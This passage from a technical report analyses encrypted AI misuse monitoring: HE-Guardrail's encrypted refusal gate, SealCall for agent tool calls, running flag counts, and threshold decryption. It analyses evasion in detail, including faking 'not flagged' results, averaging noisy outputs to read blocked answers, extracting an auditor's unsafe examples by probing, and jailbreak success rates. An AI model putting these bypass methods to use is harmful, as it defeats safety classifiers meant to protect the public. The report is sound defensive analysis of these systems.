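| Worked example | 1 | 10 | 5% | 1.5 | 11 | 7 times |
| Anthropic, small classifier first | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.3 | 4 | 3 times |
| Anthropic, probe first | 0 | 10 | 5.5% | 0.55 | 10 | 18 times |

The more computation the first stage saves on unencrypted prompts, the more the provider has to add when prompts are encrypted. This added computation comes on top of the overhead of encryption itself.

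In the worked example, a provider would do better to drop the first stage and use 10 units instead of 11. Anthropic's probe is still worth keeping because it detects things that the separate classifier misses, and the two scores are easy to combine under encryption. The weights 0.55 and 0.45 are in the ratio 11 to 9, so a TFHE server can multiply the scores by 11 and 9, add them and compare the sum with a rescaled cut-off.

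To match the monitor that runs on unencrypted prompts exactly, the server would also need to check that the probe's score reached the escalation cut-off. This takes a comparison and one more lookup to combine two flags. Without the check, the monitor could catch some misuse that the probe alone would miss, but it would also produce new false positives, so the provider would need to recalibrate the final cut-off.

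If both classifiers have to run anyway, they can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slower one.

### Decrypting the first-stage flag

The provider could get the saving back by having someone decrypt the first-stage flag. *CryptoEmu* (2021) describes an emulator for encrypted programs that does this at every branch. The server sends the encrypted decision to the user's machine, which decrypts it and sends back the answer. In the worked example, the computation falls to 1.5 units again. At Bel-0's speed, if 5.5% of a million daily prompts reached the second stage, that stage would need 4 eight-GPU machines instead of 58.

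In exchange, the provider learns which prompts look suspicious, and nearly all of them are harmless. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, a million prompts would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags, so the provider would learn of about 109 prompts that the full monitor clears for every one it flags.

These false alarms also follow a pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The provider can infer little about a person from one escalation, but if 60 of someone's 200 prompts are escalated, it could guess that the person works in a laboratory.

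A dishonest server could learn much more, because the user's machine can't check which calculation produced the bit it decrypts. The server could send one bit of an encrypted token number instead of a flag. Sixteen such bits identify any token in a vocabulary of 50,000, so about 2,000 answers would reveal a 128-token prompt. CryptoEmu assumes that the server is honest. Allowing only one decryption per prompt slows the attack, but *A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* notes that FHE offers no way to verify which function the server computed.

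A user who wants help with a weapon can also cheat by changing the software on their machine to always return 0, so that the second stage never runs.

An honest machine could hide real escalations among decoys by also escalating a random 5% of the unsuspicious prompts. About half of all escalations would then be decoys, and the computation required would rise from 1.5 to about 2 units. Decoys protect individual prompts better than they protect someone whose prompts are often escalated.

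If a business encrypts all its users' prompts under one key, the server could also select prompts for the second stage without decrypting anything. From each batch of 1,000 prompts, it would move the 50 with the highest first-stage scores into 50 fixed places, then run the second stage on those 50 without knowing which they are. If a 128-token prompt takes up 1,024 blocks, filling the 50 places takes about 51 million lookups (50 × 1,000 × 1,024), plus a few million to rank the scores. That is about 1% of the 4.6 billion lookups estimated earlier for running a guard model on a single prompt. However, the capacity is fixed, so if 60 prompts in a batch are suspicious, ten of them miss the second stage, and an attacker could fill the places deliberately.

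### Highest scores, totals and counts

A monitor often needs to combine many scores. It may act on the highest score in an answer, the total over a conversation or the number of flags on an account. The server can keep all three as encrypted running values.

A monitor can track the highest score in the same way as the secret-bid auction in Zama's *Branching in FHE*. The auction program compares each new bid with the highest so far and selects the larger. The stored ciphertext changes every time, even if the highest bid doesn't, so an observer can't tell whether the new bid was higher.

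For scores from 0 to 7, the server can compare and select with one lookup. If m is the highest score so far and s is the new one, the server computes s − m + 8, which lies between 1 and 15. The table returns 0 for values up to 8 and the excess over 8 for larger values, and the server adds the result to m. If m is 3 and s is 5, the server looks up 10, gets 2 and raises m to 5. If the next score is 2, it looks up 5 and gets 0, so m stays at 5. The additions slowly build up noise in m, so the server needs an extra lookup to refresh m every 16 tokens or so.

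If the monitor only has to detect whether any token reached the cut-off, the server can compare each score separately and add up the resulting flags. A 4-bit ciphertext can hold the sum of 15 flags, and one lookup turns that sum into a 1 if any flag was 1. For 200 tokens, this takes 200 lookups for the comparisons, 14 for the groups of flags and 1 to combine the groups, in only three rounds.

Reacting to single tokens causes false alarms, so Anthropic's probe uses a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. This suits CKKS fairly well, although each update uses up a level. In TFHE, rounding can keep the average from rising. If scores are whole numbers and each new score counts for one-eighth of the average, a long run of 3s would never raise an average of 0, because 3/8 rounds down to 0 every time.

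Suppose a monitor keeps a running total over a conversation, adding 0 points for a turn rated low, 1 for medium, 2 for high and 3 for severe, and acts when the total reaches 12. The server adds each turn's points and uses one lookup to cap the sum at 12. The sum before capping is at most 15, so it fits in 4 bits. The same table could subtract a point each turn, without another lookup, so that earlier points gradually stop counting. An uncapped total would need several blocks, with more lookups to carry digits between them.

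If the number of flags on an account matters only once it reaches ten, the server can cap the count at 10. It can then add up to five new flags before each lookup, because the total will not exceed 15.

| Running value | Example | Lookups, including the final comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 200 tokens, scores from 0 to 7 | 212 |
| Any token at or above the cut-off | 200 tokens | 215 |
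| Total | 20 turns, 0 to 3 points each | 21 |
| Number of flags | 1,000 prompts | 201 |

For a million accounts with 1,000 prompts each, counting flags would take the eight GPUs in Zama's tests about nine minutes.

Counting also means that only one bit per account has to be decrypted, showing whether the count reached ten. That reveals far less than a flag for each prompt, and Apple once designed a count-based disclosure system for photos on the same idea. But the limit has to suit the number of prompts. At a false positive rate of 2%, a person who sends 1,000 harmless prompts gets about 20 false flags and will almost certainly pass a limit of ten. At 0.05%, a person who sends 1,000 harmless prompts a month gets one false flag every two months on average. The server has a count of each account's prompts, so it can raise the limit for heavy users.

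### Keeping state between sessions

A running count works only if the server keeps the encrypted count between sessions and the user keeps the same secret key, because the server can't add ciphertexts made under different keys. A user who reinstalls the software and generates a new key therefore starts again from zero, unless the provider ties each account to one key. The server could convert the old count to the new key, but only with a conversion key that the user makes, and a hostile user could supply a false one.

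The server has to store the count. If the user's device stored it, the user could send back an old copy or encrypt a fresh zero. The counts for a million accounts take up only about 5 gigabytes.

Changing the classifier can also make old counts misleading, because the provider can't go back and reassess old flags. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Its biology classifiers were also broad, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. A biologist's encrypted count from July could consist mostly of flags that the new classifier would not have produced. The provider would have to reset the counts after each such change, or keep the encrypted prompts and rescore them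 all.

### Misuse spread over several turns

A running total of the scores for each turn can catch a conversation in which every turn is slightly suspicious. If an attacker splits a request into pieces that look harmless and each score zero, the total is also zero, so detecting the attack requires a classifier that reads the pieces together.

Doing this under encryption takes a lot of computation. Ten prompts and ten answers of 128 tokens each come to 2,560 tokens, so the attention step has to process about 400 times as many pairs of tokens as it would for a single 128-token prompt. The server could store encrypted intermediate results to avoid starting again at each turn, but it would still have to relate every new token to all the earlier ones. It also can't limit this work to conversations that seem to be becoming dangerous.

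Misuse by agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may become apparent only after many turns. In one test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the model tried to build attacks on a component of the Chrome browser. Anthropic reports in its system card that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

Providers also search past traffic for patterns. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A provider could keep encrypted prompts for just as long. At Bel-0's size of about 0.5 megabytes per prompt, a million prompts a day would take up 15 terabytes over 30 days. But an investigator who notices something odd in one conversation normally opens related ones, and each choice of what to open next is a branch. With encrypted records, the provider would have to decide in advance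 what pattern to look for and run the whole search on every account.

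## Blocking an answer without learning that it was blocked

A provider that flags a prompt learns that it looks like misuse. Blocking only requires keeping the answer from the user, and a server can do this under encryption without learning whether it blocked anything. HE-Guardrail, which Min and colleagues published in September 2026, does this by running existing safety classifiers on encrypted prompts and replacing the chatbot's answer with a refusal if the encrypted score falls on the unsafe side of a cut-off.

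HE-Guardrail uses CKKS throughout rather than TFHE. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, count 20 CKKS-based systems that have run encrypted language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### What the system assumes

The server is honest but curious, meaning it carries out the prescribed calculation correctly but may try to learn the prompt from anything it sees. The user holds the secret key and also follows the protocol, but may encrypt any text, including a jailbreak, and may search the decrypted result for an answer that the system was designed to hide.

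Earlier work mostly ignores malicious users. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that both sides follow the protocol and considers only what each could learn from the other's messages.

The assumption that users follow the protocol still matters. One of the three classifiers, Llama Guard, needs its own copy of the prompt, wrapped in instructions. If the user's device prepared both copies, a dishonest user could send a harmful prompt to the chatbot and a harmless one to Llama Guard. The server could prevent this by building Llama Guard's copy from the ciphertexts sent to the chatbot. The other two classifiers don't have this problem because their input is the chatbot's internal numbers as it processes the prompt.

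### The gate and the mixture

HE-Guardrail's score p is high for harmless prompts, the opposite of the misuse scores described so far. The server compares it with the cut-off δ to get a gate:

g = (1 + sign(p − δ)) / 2

The gate g should be 1 if p is above δ and 0 if it is below. CKKS can only approximate the sign function, so the computed g is close to 0 or 1 but not exact.

The server applies the gate to every token of the answer. Y is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3, with a 1 at the token the chatbot chose and 0 everywhere else. R is the same kind of list for the matching token of a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The server returns the mixture

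gY + (1 − g)R

and the user's device decrypts it and picks the token with the largest entry. An open gate gives the chatbot's token and a closed one gives the refusal's. The refusal is usually shorter than the longest permitted answer, so the server fills the remaining places with a token that marks the end of the text. The number of ciphertexts therefore doesn't reveal which prompts it refused.

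The chatbot always continues from its own token, not the one the user receives, so it writes the whole harmful answer even when the gate is closed. A refusal therefore takes as much computation as an answer.

### Hiding what is left of the answer

A gate of 0.01 instead of 0 leaves a trace of the blocked answer. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens, where Y = (1, 0, 0, 0) and R = (0, 0, 0, 1). The mixture is then (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The largest entry marks the refusal token and the second largest marks the blocked token, so a user could read the whole answer one token at a time.

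The server therefore adds (1 − g)ξ, where ξ is a list of small random numbers that it draws again for every token and keeps secret. This noise is almost at full strength when the gate is closed and nearly vanishes when it is open. In the example, ξ = (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05). The table's first row gives the published result, and the other two rows apply the same noise to other gate values.

| Gate | Mixture without noise | Mixture with noise |
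| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) | (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | (0.56, −0.04, 0.08, 0.48) |
| 0.99 | (0.99, 0, 0, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01) |

With a gate of 0.01, the third entry is now the second largest, and it has nothing to do with the answer. With a gate of 0.5, the noise doesn't help, because the blocked token has the largest entry. A gate comes out near 0.5 only if the score is extremely close to the cut-off, but a patient user could look for wordings that produce such a score.

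A user can also weaken the block by sending the same blocked prompt many times and averaging the results, which shrinks the noise by the square root of the number of tries but leaves the trace unchanged. In the example, the noise is about ten times as large as the trace. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the user would need roughly 5,000 tries to make the blocked tokens stand out, assuming the chatbot gives the same answer each time. At Bel-0's speed, that would take about a week. A trace a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many tries, or nearly two years.

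Min and colleagues don't derive how much noise is enough. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a related problem, in which an attacker sees many decrypted CKKS results and tries to work out the secret key from their small errors. The proof shows that security stays at the same level if the width of the noise grows with the square root of the number of results released. By that rule, 10,000 results need noise 100 times as wide as a single result does. A provider that used HE-Guardrail would probably have to limit how many results each user can collect, or choose the noise based on that number.

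### How well the classifiers did

Min and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chatbot and ran it on one Nvidia H200 GPU, with the classifier on a second. They padded the inputs to 2,048 tokens and allowed answers of up to 200. They tested three classifiers:

- Llama Guard 3-8B is a separate language model that reads the prompt. The server compares the model's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its first word of output.
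- JBShield-D uses the 4,096 numbers that the chatbot's last layer produces for the prompt's final token. It measures how closely they match one direction typical of harmful requests and another typical of jailbreaks, and blocks the answer only if both measurements reach their cut-offs.
- GradSafe-Zero calculates how the chatbot's weights would have to change to make a compliant reply more likely, then compares these changes with the ones that unsafe prompts produce. This requires running the network backwards under encryption. The weights themselves never change, so they stay readable to the server, which makes this much cheaper than encrypted training.

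The test set contained 2,215 attack prompts or sessions from six families (IJP, GCG, AutoDAN, DrAttack, MultiJail and ActorAttack) and 1,805 harmless prompts. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such classifiers on security, efficiency and usefulness together, and the evaluation follows this approach. An attack succeeds if it gets past the classifier and another model judges the chatbot's answer harmful.

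The encrypted classifiers made the same decision as the unencrypted versions 99.7% of the time. The attack figures in the table are averages over the six families.

| | No classifier | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that pass the classifier | – | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Attacks that succeed | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | – | 33 (1.83%) | 1 (0.06%) | 3 (0.17%) |
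| Extra GPU memory | – | 140 GiB | 5 GiB | 110 GiB |

These averages give each family the same weight, although the families range from 100 to 1,000 attacks. If each attack counts equally instead, about 297 succeed without a classifier, 227 with Llama Guard, 294 with GradSafe and 297 with JBShield. JBShield blocked about 190 attacks, but none of them would have succeeded without it. Llama Guard blocked about half of all attacks, but only about 70 of them would have produced a harmful answer. The share of attacks a classifier blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

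Llama Guard's results also varied widely between attack families. It cut GCG's success rate from 13% to 2%, but ActorAttack's only from 16.3% to 16.2%. ActorAttack spreads a request over several turns, and all three classifiers let through at least 98.5% of its sessions.

The encrypted and unencrypted decisions are nearly identical, so these results come from the classifiers, not the encryption. Better classifiers could fit into the same system. JBShield needs little memory because it only uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed, and a better-trained probe, like the one Anthropic uses, could replace it and need similar resources. However, Min and colleagues leave out classifiers that read the finished answer, because these can't start until the chatbot is done. Anthropic's gains from reading the answer together with the prompt suggest that leaving them out to save time may greatly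 reduce detection.

Llama Guard can also run without extra memory. One CKKS ciphertext has room for 16 inputs of 2,048 tokens. The server can put the chatbot's input and Llama Guard's input side by side in the same ciphertexts and apply different weights to each. Every request then takes up two places, so the server can handle only 8 requests at once instead of 16.

### Why the added latency is zero

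Min and colleagues report that none of the three classifiers adds latency. They compare the time from the user's request to the release of the complete answer, with and without the classifier. The classifier runs on the other GPU and always finishes before the chatbot has produced all 200 encrypted tokens, which it must generate one after another.

The difference says nothing about how long the user waits in total. Results from other systems suggest that the wait could be anywhere from minutes to hours:

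- Yu and colleagues' Cachemir takes just under 100 seconds per token with Llama-3-8B on a GPU, so 200 tokens would take about five and a half hours.
- The first version of Park and colleagues' system, at 33 seconds per token, would need almost two hours.
- A later version, which Park and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, takes 15 seconds to produce the first token and 1 second for each one after that on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards. It would finish in about three and a half minutes.

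A classifier can be slow and still finish before an encrypted chatbot completes its answer. It would have less time if the answer were short. Most of the wait for a one-word answer comes from processing the prompt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes 94.5 seconds for 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on one H100, or 25.3 seconds on eight. GradSafe starts its backward pass only after the chatbot has processed the prompt, so it would delay a one-word answer. It would also delay the first words of a long answer on a service that sends tokens as they are ready, as Bel-0 does.

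Running Llama Guard on a second GPU roughly doubles the hardware needed for each request, even if the user doesn't notice any delay.

### What TFHE would do differently

Min and colleagues didn't build a TFHE version, so this part is inferred from how the scheme works. The chatbot and any large classifier would have to stay in CKKS, because running a model of this size in TFHE would take billions of lookups. The server could convert the score and the chosen tokens to TFHE at the end and apply the gate there.

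The gate would then be exact, because an encrypted lookup returns a 0 or a 1 and, with Zama's current settings, is practically never wrong. A gate of exactly 0 removes the answer completely, so no noise is needed to hide traces of it. Small conversion errors could still put a score very close to the cut-off on the wrong side, but the user would get either the answer or the refusal, never a readable blend of the two.

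The mixture would also be smaller in TFHE, which can store a token as a 17-bit number in nine 2-bit blocks, while the list in CKKS fills four large ciphertexts. The server knows the refusal's text, so it can write that text into the lookup tables and choose between the answer and the refusal with one lookup per block. This takes nine lookups per token, or 1,800 for a 200-token answer, which the eight GPUs in Zama's tests could do in less than a hundredth of a second.

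TFHE has its own leak, though, because anyone with the secret key can subtract the message from a decrypted result and examine the remaining noise. Kluczniak, in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice*, warns that this noise may depend on the computation that produced it, so a user might learn something about a blocked answer from it. Hiding it by adding noise would take an exponentially larger amount, which makes every ciphertext bigger. Kluczniak instead randomises the bootstrapping, which removes this dependence but takes 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 seconds for ordinary bootstrapping in the same software.

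Other methods may need less computation. Bourse and Izabachène (2022), in *Plug-and-play sanitization for TFHE*, found that sanitizing a ciphertext adds almost no computation to an ordinary bootstrapping if the server has prepared enough random numbers in advance. Hwang (2025), in *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*, randomises only the input and output of the bootstrapping. The paper also describes a way for users to prove that their keys are properly formed, which would partly address the threat of dishonest users. HE-Guardrail assumes that users are honest.

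### Refusing without knowing

The server never learns the gate's value, so it has no flag and no record of what it refused. The user does learn it, because the refusal is a fixed, easily recognised text. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the provider can see the flag and the user often can't.

Because the provider can't see which prompts were blocked, it learns of mistaken refusals only when users complain. Llama Guard blocked 1.37% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. At that rate, a million harmless prompts a day would lead to 13,700 mistaken refusals.

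Attackers benefit too, since they can test different wordings without anyone noticing. GCG attacks still succeeded 2% of the time with Llama Guard in place. If each attempt independently has that chance, a user would have an even chance of at least one success after about 35 attempts, which would take just over an hour at Bel-0's speed. On an ordinary service, the provider would see Llama Guard flag nearly all of those attempts and could close the account long before the 35th.

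Most of what providers do about serious misuse comes after the refusal. ChatGPT may warn people who ask for child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI may suspend them or permanently remove their accounts if they keep trying, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). An encrypted service could include a general warning in its refusal text, but the provider wouldn't know whom it had warned. The text could also point people to help, as OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) describes.

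The server could also imitate a suspension by keeping an encrypted count of an account's refusals and blocking every later answer once the count reaches a limit. Nobody at the provider would know that the account was suspended, and the user could open another one.

A provider cannot report misuse without the content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports. OpenAI says these reports may include information about the user and the illegal material itself. It also referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

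Blocking alone is enough if the answer itself would cause the harm, the misuse is recognizable from a single prompt, and rewording the prompt doesn't evade the classifier. Requests for dangerous technical instructions fit these conditions best, provided the classifier is much harder to evade than the three in these tests.

An encrypted gate does little against influence campaigns, whose individual posts can look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a fake think tank whose website was full of copied academic work. OpenAI banned the accounts behind it. An encrypted gate would probably have let most of the posts through, and OpenAI could not have started its investigation from them.

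Blocking an answer also doesn't stop a user who is planning violence, because the user can act without it. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence but didn't tell the police. The following February, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Jeong, 2026). OpenAI says the conversations didn't meet its standard for contacting the police, and nobody has established that a report would have prevented the killings. With an encrypted gate, OpenAI would not have known about the activity, so it could not have suspended the account over it or considered reporting it.

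## Who can open the flag

An encrypted flag is useless to a provider until someone decrypts it, and FHE has no separate key for flags. This leads to a short argument against monitoring encrypted prompts:

1. A flag has the same secret key as the prompt it came from.
2. Whoever can open one can open the other.
3. So a provider that can read flags can read prompts.

The first premise is hard to get around. The user could give the server a conversion key, which turns ciphertexts under the user's key into ciphertexts under the provider's key, to use only on the flag. But the conversion key works on every ciphertext under the user's key, so the server could convert the prompt as well.

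The second premise is true of keys, since a key that decrypts flags can also decrypt prompts. The key holder decrypts a ciphertext (a, b) by subtracting a·s from b and rounding, whether it contains a flag or a piece of a prompt. But the provider doesn't have to hold the key, and whoever does can refuse to decrypt anything except flags. Every proposal for reading flags without reading prompts relies on one of these two facts.

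Two hard cases test how well a proposal works, and both also arise when decrypting first-stage flags. In one, a hostile user's device always answers "not flagged". In the other, a dishonest provider submits one bit of a prompt disguised as a flag. The key holder can't tell the disguised bit from a real flag by inspection, because both look like random numbers.

### The user opens the flag and reports it

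In the simplest arrangement, the user's device decrypts the flag and sends the provider a 0 or a 1. The provider never has the key, but the monitor catches only people who haven't modified the software to send a false result.

A proof of correct decryption would stop this lie. When the user opens an account, the device registers a few encryptions of zero, which tie the account to one secret key. Later, it sends each flag with a zero-knowledge proof that it has a key that fits the registered ciphertexts and decrypts the flag to 0. The proof reveals nothing else. A user whose prompt was flagged can't produce this proof, and if they send nothing, the provider can hold back the chatbot's answer until a proof arrives.

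According to Gardrat and colleagues, Zama's library already includes a related kind of proof, called a proof of encryption, which lets a user show that a ciphertext is properly formed. It doesn't cover decryption, and it can't show that the encrypted text is the user's real prompt.

Proofs of decryption make the disguised prompt more dangerous, because the device would certify whatever bit the provider had extracted. About 2,000 such answers would reveal a 128-token prompt, as described in the section on multi-stage monitors. The server needs to prove to the device that it obtained the ciphertext by running the agreed classifier on the user's prompt. Cryptographers are working on such proofs, and the reading list for a talk hosted by Carmin.tv (2024) includes a paper by Manulis and Nguyen on adding verifiability to FHE. But proving that a calculation is correct usually takes far more computing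 than doing it, and running a guard model under encryption already takes a lot.

### When the checked party wants the answer

None of this matters much if the key holder also wants an honest result. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SealCall, a system built for this situation. It checks AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by calling tools such as email and calendars.

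In one of their examples, a company lets an agent read its internal price list but tells it to send a customer only the public version of a quotation. An outside auditing firm could check each email before the agent sends it, but the firm would then see the company's internal costs and its customers' names. SealCall separates the work into three domains. The agent runs in one, the auditing firm's server in another, and a controller that the user trusts in the third. The controller holds the secret key and decides whether a tool call goes ahead:

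1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the controller collects the user's instructions, the call and the relevant history.
2. The controller turns these into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and encrypts it under CKKS.
3. The auditing server compares the encrypted list with up to 32 encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns an encrypted similarity for each.
4. The controller decrypts the similarities, takes the highest and compares it with a cut-off.
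5. If the score is below the cut-off, the controller checks that the call hasn't changed in the meantime and releases it. If the result is late or malformed, the call stays blocked.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 recorded tool calls, 535 of them unsafe, and it had an F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. SealCall's score corresponds to catching about five in six unsafe calls. Scoring one call under encryption took 0.176 seconds on a single thread of a laptop processor, or 0.663 seconds including the preparation of the text. In separate tests, all 760 encrypted results gave the same decisions as unencrypted scoring.

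Simpler scoring did better in the same framework. The table lists F1 scores and false alarms for all 1,252 calls, and times for one trained model of each kind.

| Scoring method | F1 | Safe calls blocked | Time per encrypted scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SealCall's unsafe examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s |
| The average of the unsafe examples | 0.818 | 12.0% | 0.016 s |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s |
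| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.3 s |

SealCall's advantage over logistic regression is that the controller can look up which unsafe example a blocked call resembles. SealCall has a more serious weakness in judging whether the user has authorised a call. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios in which the tool call stayed the same and only the user's authorisation changed. Each scenario had a safe and an unsafe case, both written in two wordings. Neither SealCall nor any other method they tested on these scenarios got all four versions right in any scenario.

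The second premise still holds in SealCall. The controller can decrypt both the score and the text, which is harmless because it had the text to begin with. A controller that ignored every alarm would harm only its own user. A server could return a piece of the input disguised as a score, but it would learn little because the controller doesn't report the result. The server may still notice what the agent does next.

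The same design gives no protection against a hostile user. The user's own machine would prepare the numbers to be scored, decrypt the result and decide whether to act on it, and the user could cheat at each step. The user could also steal the auditor's examples. Luo and colleagues point out that a controller can recover them by sending lists with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, since each similarity is then one number from an example. With lists of 256 numbers, 256 queries would reveal every example, and the user could then search for wordings that resemble none of them.

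SealCall also assumes that the server computes honestly. Luo and colleagues say that a malicious server could return a false score, and that preventing this would require verifiable computation.

### How answers can give away the key

Reporting a flag can endanger the key as well as the prompt. The toy ciphertext from the section on depth encrypts the message 1, with a = (5, 40, 22), b = 45 and noise 2. Decryption works as long as the noise stays between −7 and 7.

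A dishonest server adds 5 to b, which raises the noise to 7, and the user still reports 1. When the server adds 6, the noise reaches 8 and decryption fails, so the server can infer that the original noise was 2. It subtracts the noise and the message (which counts as 16) from b and gets 45 − 2 − 16 = 27. The entries of a whose key bit is 1 must therefore add to 27, wrapping around at 64. Only 5 + 22 does, so the key is (1, 0, 1).

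A real key has hundreds of bits, so the server needs hundreds of such equations, which it can then solve with ordinary algebra. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on TFHE that recovered a 630-bit key after 19,838 queries to the client. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day and reports a flag for each would answer that many queries in about 13 months. The device could change its key every few months, but the provider would then lose any running count encrypted under the old key.

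Longer answers are riskier than one-bit flags. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) shows that an attacker can recover the whole key of BFV, another exact scheme, from one decryption, which can return thousands of numbers.

Both attacks require a server that can choose what the client decrypts. Cryptographers have also studied an attacker who follows the rules and only looks at the results. Under IND-CPA security, the usual standard for encryption, an attacker who picks two messages and sees one of them encrypted can't tell which it was. IND-CPA-D security, which Li and Micciancio introduced in 2021, also lets the attacker see decrypted results of honest calculations on data it already knows. The attacker could work out the correct results without help, so seeing them would tell it nothing new.

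Revealing a decrypted result is unsafe in CKKS because the result is approximate. An attacker can subtract the correct answer to get the noise, which gives one exact equation about the key. TFHE and other exact schemes round the noise away, and *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) recounts that cryptographers long thought them safe for this reason. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) showed that they weren't, as did Checri, Sirdey and colleagues in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (2024).

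TFHE leaks information about the key when a table lookup fails, which happens rarely. Before rotating the table, the server rounds every number in the ciphertext, and whoever runs the server knows each rounding error. Only the numbers with a key bit of 1 affect the result. A failure therefore suggests that the rounding errors at those positions had an unusually large sum, which makes some keys more likely than others. With enough failures, the attacker can work out the key.

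The defence is to make failures so rare that nobody sees one. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) confirm that a negligible failure probability stops the known attacks of this type. This is why Zama set its library's default failure probability to 2⁻¹²⁸, though developers can raise it if they only need IND-CPA security. Meeting the stricter standard needn't slow the scheme down much, because Bernard and colleagues changed the rounding step so that the ordinary parameters meet it.

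This defence doesn't help against a server that tampers with ciphertexts, because adding 6 to b causes a failure under any parameters. The user's device has some protection, because decrypting a flag reveals its noise. Flags from an honest server have noise far below the limit, so the device can treat a flag with noise near the limit as an attack, refuse to answer and make a new key.

### The provider holds the key

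A provider that holds the key can open any prompt, so it doesn't have to rely on the user's answer or disguise anything. Users have only the company's promise not to open their prompts, perhaps backed by rules that keep the key away from the staff who handle them. Bel-0's preview, with its published key, offers users no more protection than this.

Encryption still hides the text from outsiders in this arrangement. For example, a provider that rents its computers from a cloud company could keep the key on its own premises so that the cloud company can't read users' prompts. But the provider can read both the flags and the prompts, so the argument at the start of this section still applies in full.

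### Key holders who open only flags

The provider could instead ask an independent organisation to hold the key and open nothing except flags. The organisation never needs to receive a prompt, but if it and the provider worked together, they could read everything. Shared decryption makes this harder by splitting the key among several organisations, so that a set number of them must cooperate to open anything.

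For example, the toy key (1, 0, 1) can be split among three holders. Each gets a share, which is a list of random-looking numbers, and the three shares add up to the key, wrapping around at 64. To open the toy ciphertext, each holder multiplies its share by a = (5, 40, 22) and announces the result.

| Holder | Share of the key | Announced result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (10, 3, 60) | 18 |
| Second | (20, 50, 7) | 14 |
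| Third | (35, 11, 62) | 59 |
| Total | (1, 0, 1) | 27 |

Subtracting 27 from b = 45 leaves 18, which rounds to 16, so the message is 1. Nobody had to reassemble the key, and nobody can learn anything about it from only two of the shares. All three holders have to take part in this version, but other versions need only two, so one holder can be offline.

The total of the announced results, 27, gives anyone who sees them the same exact equation about the key that the dishonest server had to find by adding noise until decryption failed. Each holder therefore has to add masking noise to its number before announcing it. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline that sets the variance of this noise at 2^λ times that of the ciphertext's own noise, where λ is the security level. At λ = 128, the masking noise is 2⁶⁴ times as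 wide. A TFHE ciphertext with q = 2⁶⁴ has no room for that, so the holders would have to convert it to a larger format first. *Tulva* (2026), a design for shared decryption among parties who don't all respond at the same time, also relies on masking noise to protect the key.

The conversion and masking apply only to the flag, so they add little computation to scoring a prompt. Gardrat and colleagues also describe Zama's library as suited to distributed decryption.

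The user still has to read the chatbot's answer, which comes back encrypted under the same key as the prompt. The simplest solution is for the user's device to make the key, keep a copy and send shares of it to the holders. A hostile user can't falsely report "not flagged", because the holders decrypt the flag without the user. But the user could send shares of the wrong key, which would make every flag decrypt to a random bit, so the holders should accept shares only with a proof that they match the key used for the prompts.

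The provider's disguised prompt is harder to deal with. Even completely honest holders would open it, because they can't tell it from a flag. They have several ways to limit the damage:

- They can repeat the calculation. A holder that has the encrypted prompt, the evaluation keys and the classifier can run the classifier again and check that it gets the same ciphertext. This doubles the cost of scoring.
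- They can repeat it for a random 1% of flags. A provider that needs 2,000 disguised bits to read a prompt would then escape detection about twice in a billion attempts. A provider that needs only one bit would escape 99% of the time.
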